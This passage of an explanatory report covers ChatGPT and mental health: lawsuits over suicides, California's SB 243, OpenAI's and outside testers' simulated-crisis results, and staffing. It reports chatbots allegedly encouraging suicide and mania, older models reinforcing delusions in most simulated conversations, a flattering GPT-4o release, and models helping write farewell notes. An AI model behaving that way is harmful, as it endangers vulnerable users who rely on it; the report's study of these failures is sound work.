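- **June:** A Canadian mother sued in California over her daughter's suicide, as Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reported. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* appears to describe the same case, in which the mother blames the chatbot's design.
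- **July:** A man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he attempted suicide. Carroll (2026), in *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, connects the case with GPT-4o. The suit blames a lack of safeguards, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.
- **October:** Tech Justice Law (2026), which had helped bring seven of the suits filed in November 2025, announced three more in San Francisco. They concern the death of a 15-year-old and harm to other users' mental health.

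These suits do not show that harm from ChatGPT was becoming more common. People may sue long after the conversations they describe, and publicity about earlier cases brings law firms new clients. Plaintiffs claiming strict product liability need not prove that OpenAI was careless, but they must still show that the product's design caused the injury, which is difficult, especially when the person was already ill.

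On April 9, a woman sued OpenAI anonymously to prevent harm. She said she was in immediate danger from a former boyfriend who had recently left a mental health facility and would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before, when it first learned of the situation. A San Francisco judge ordered that the account stay blocked and gave OpenAI until April 17 to hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The woman's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who also represents the Raines, said the court had done in less than a day what OpenAI had refused to do for months, a claim that conflicts with the company's account of when it learned of the danger.

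Blocking an account is quick and does not require a court to decide what causes psychosis or violence. But it works only when somebody outside the conversation knows about the danger, and the man could presumably open another account or use a different chatbot.

### Regulators and state law

The US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, ordering OpenAI and six other companies, including Meta, Snap and Character.AI, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers. The commission demanded this information for a study, so the orders did not accuse any company of breaking the law, although such a study can lead to enforcement.

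California's SB 243, which took effect on January 1, 2026, imposes duties on operators of chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. An operator must have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

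A person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, so a family does not have to persuade a regulator to act. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, the state's law on catastrophic risk.

SB 243 does more to address chatbots with no crisis procedure than those whose procedure sometimes fails. ChatGPT was already recommending hotlines in 2025, when OpenAI admitted that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations. A company might adopt and publish the required procedure and show the hotline at the right moment, and its model might still give a dangerous answer 200 messages later.

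States can also use their general powers. CBS News has reported that Florida is suing both OpenAI and Altman.

### The end of GPT-4o and the rules for teenagers

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It had first removed the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying customers within days because so many people objected. Users protested again in February, and some described losing a companion.

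The protests are some evidence of the emotional reliance that OpenAI had tried to measure in 2025, though some protesters may simply have preferred GPT-4o's writing. Such a model is hard to withdraw because the people most upset by its removal may include those it was affecting most. According to Transluce, developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface in August, so people may still have been able to talk to it in other companies' products after its removal from ChatGPT.

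In January 2026 OpenAI began using its age-prediction system, which it had announced the previous autumn, to apply stricter rules to minors. The system estimates a person's age from their account and behaviour, and adults it misclassifies can prove their age.

Any such system will mistake some adults for minors and some minors for adults. In a hypothetical example, 100 of every 1,000 users are minors. The system correctly identifies 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 adults, or 45 people. One in three people under the stricter rules would then be an adult, while ten minors would still get the adult version. OpenAI could catch more minors by flagging people on weaker evidence, but more adults would have to prove their age.

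OpenAI trains its models not to engage in romantic role play with users it believes are under 18, or present themselves to those users as a substitute for real relationships. The models should also encourage teenagers who need support to talk to a parent, teacher, counsellor or other trusted person. OpenAI wrote that it had built these rules into the later stages of GPT-6 Astra's training so that the model would apply them more consistently.

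The company also introduced a safeguard called safety context, which combines warning signs from separate conversations. For example, someone might write on Monday that nothing matters any more, then ask on Thursday how to find a new home for a much-loved dog. Neither message is alarming on its own, but together they might call for a gentle question. OpenAI reported significant gains for Astra on conversations where the danger becomes clear only from the wider context.

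Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI would allow erotic conversations for adults. In August 2026, the company was still using a filter to block graphic erotic content for users of any age, according to *GPT-5.6* (2026), its system card for that month's ChatGPT update.

### OpenAI's test results

OpenAI now tests its models in long conversations with a simulated user in distress, whose messages change in response to the model's replies. It reports the share of those replies that comply with its policies. The conversations are deliberately difficult, and OpenAI runs the tests without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

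| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

The June update was a large improvement on self-harm, but the August models lost part of that improvement. 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies on self-harm broke OpenAI's rules, three times the rate of the model it replaced. OpenAI called this a statistically significant regression.

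Scores on the simpler self-harm test, which checks only the last reply in a conversation, barely changed, from 93.7% for the June model to 93.4% for Sol. A company that used only this test would have missed the decline. This fits what OpenAI had said a year earlier about its safeguards failing in long exchanges, and it is a good argument for the newer test.

OpenAI released the update anyway. It said that tests with real users showed no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and that it would investigate why the two kinds of evidence differed. The simulated users may have been more difficult for Sol to handle than real people are. But real crises are so rare that a trial has to be very large to detect a change in how the model treats people in crisis. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, about 1,500 of every million weekly users would show explicit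 signs of suicidal planning.

The decision resembles OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, which it came to regret. OpenAI released that version because users liked it, despite its own testers' doubts. This time it had better evidence for release, because it was counting bad replies instead of measuring popularity, and Sol still did better on self-harm than GPT-5.3 Instant had. It also had stronger evidence against release, because it now had a measured decline in one of the areas it cared about most, not just testers' impressions.

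GPT-6 Astra, released in September, improved on Sol in all three areas. Later that month, OpenAI added two less capable models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the same system card. Neither showed a statistically significant change from its GPT-5.6 counterpart.

The August card also contained OpenAI's first published scores for teenagers. Sol scored 80.8% on difficult conversations about eating disorders, up from 63.5% for the June model, and 92.1% on emotional reliance, down from 93.7%. OpenAI wrote that none of the differences between the new models and their predecessors were statistically significant. If that includes the 17-percentage-point rise on eating disorders, that test probably used about 50 cases or fewer, too few to detect a moderate change in either direction. Astra later improved on Sol in all six teenage categories, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders.

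On September 23, OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) broadened the company's testing by adding a public benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. This one also covers ordinary situations, such as coping with stress or supporting a friend, and measures whether the model's answers are helpful as well as safe. This is useful because a model could score well for safety by giving every unhappy person a hotline number, yet help almost none of them. Two weeks later, OpenAI included the benchmark in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its system card for an October update.

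### What outside testers found

Transluce, the nonprofit laboratory that later joined OpenAI's embedded assessment scheme, published a much larger test on August 31. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 77 model versions from eight developers and 157 invented users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges checked the conversations for 14 kinds of behaviour, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

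GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the simulated conversations, while the newest models did so in roughly 2% to 36%. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they were more likely than the older ones to help the user reach another person for support.

The remaining problems mostly arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. For example, recent models would still help with a story about suicide even when the details suggested that the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped write farewell notes. A novelist can make the same request for good reasons, so refusing every such request would fail many writers, but a model that never asked a question might miss someone in danger.

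OpenAI's scores of about 98% on mental health are for individual replies, while Transluce's figures are for whole conversations, so the worse end of that range does not necessarily contradict them. Transluce's conversations averaged about 20 messages, of which the model wrote perhaps ten. If 1.9% of replies broke the rules, as they did for Sol, and each reply failed independently, about 17% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one bad reply (1 − 0.981^10). Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, and the two organisations also use different rules. Even so, the chance of at least one bad reply rises with the length of a conversation, so a score of 98% per reply is less reassuring for someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours.

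Developers often point out that their finished products have protections that tests of the model alone leave out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to check whether models were safer in those products. Transluce found that, apart from banners directing people to crisis services, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than through the API. The newest models it tested were released in July, so the results do not cover Astra or the protections OpenAI added later.

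Other researchers can check Transluce's conclusions because it published its transcripts, its scoring rules and a template of its agreements with the companies. This helps address any doubts about independence that the developers' cooperation might raise. The limits of the GPT-4o comparison matter more, because Transluce could test that older model only through the programming interface, and the model may have behaved differently in ChatGPT.

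A smaller test in May had reached a similar conclusion about unclear cases. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that Mpathic had tested six major models in conversations of 10 to 15 turns. Its suicide-risk benchmark used 300 role plays designed by 50 licensed clinicians, and the models generally handled explicit risk better than ambiguous signs. A second benchmark tested whether they noticed eating disorders that users described as dieting, discipline or fitness.

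The harshest judgement concerned teenagers. On October 8, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had tested OpenAI's version of ChatGPT for teenagers extensively and found that it failed in five key areas. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra had improved in every teenage category. The disagreement is partly about standards. OpenAI sets its own, and a model can improve on the company's test cases but still fall short of what a child safety group considers acceptable, so both findings could be correct.

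### What the tests can show about cause

These tests measure how models behave and don't follow real people. Simulation let Transluce present the same crisis to every model without putting anyone at risk, and so establish that the newer ones reinforce delusions less. The tests can't show whether fewer people become ill as a result. A delusional reply might not persuade a healthy person, and a good reply might come too late for someone who has not slept for days.

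The results make one part of the plaintiffs' argument more plausible. If GPT-4o reinforced delusions in most of the simulated conversations and later models did so much less often, then chatbots do not inevitably behave this way. But that does not prove that OpenAI could have built a safer model in 2024, or that GPT-4o's replies caused any particular death.

OpenAI is better placed than outsiders to study whether its models cause mental-health problems. It can give a new version to randomly chosen users and compare how often they and users of the old version later show signs of suicidal planning, mania or heavy reliance. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference would probably be an effect of the model. In August OpenAI reported comparing the models' replies in this way, but not what happened to the users. The company already runs such trials, so measuring the outcomes would not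 change which version anyone receives. This matters because some may object to experimenting on vulnerable people.

### Who is responsible for the work

In 2025 the Safety Systems department was mainly responsible for the mental-health work. Andrea Vallone, the manager most closely involved, led the department's model policy team, which shaped how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. She had left OpenAI by early 2026, and Heidecke, the head of the department, left in July, within about seven months of her departure.

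Mental-health work probably stayed in Safety Systems, but OpenAI may have begun to treat it partly as a health subject. In the August system card, the company put the simulated mental-health conversations in the safety chapter. A month later, in Astra's card, it moved them to the health chapter, alongside tests of medical advice. The move might reflect a larger role for the health team, or only a change in how the card was organized.

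The Preparedness team did not take on mental health. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) still lists biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement as the Tracked Categories. OpenAI had a reasonable case for leaving mental health off that list, because it does not clearly meet the framework's five criteria.

In its August update, OpenAI determined whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the High threshold in each Tracked Category and applied the safeguards that its framework requires. For self-harm, it reported a significant decline in the model's score and promised to keep monitoring. It had not published a score below which it would delay the release, so the threefold rise in unsafe replies did not break any rule.
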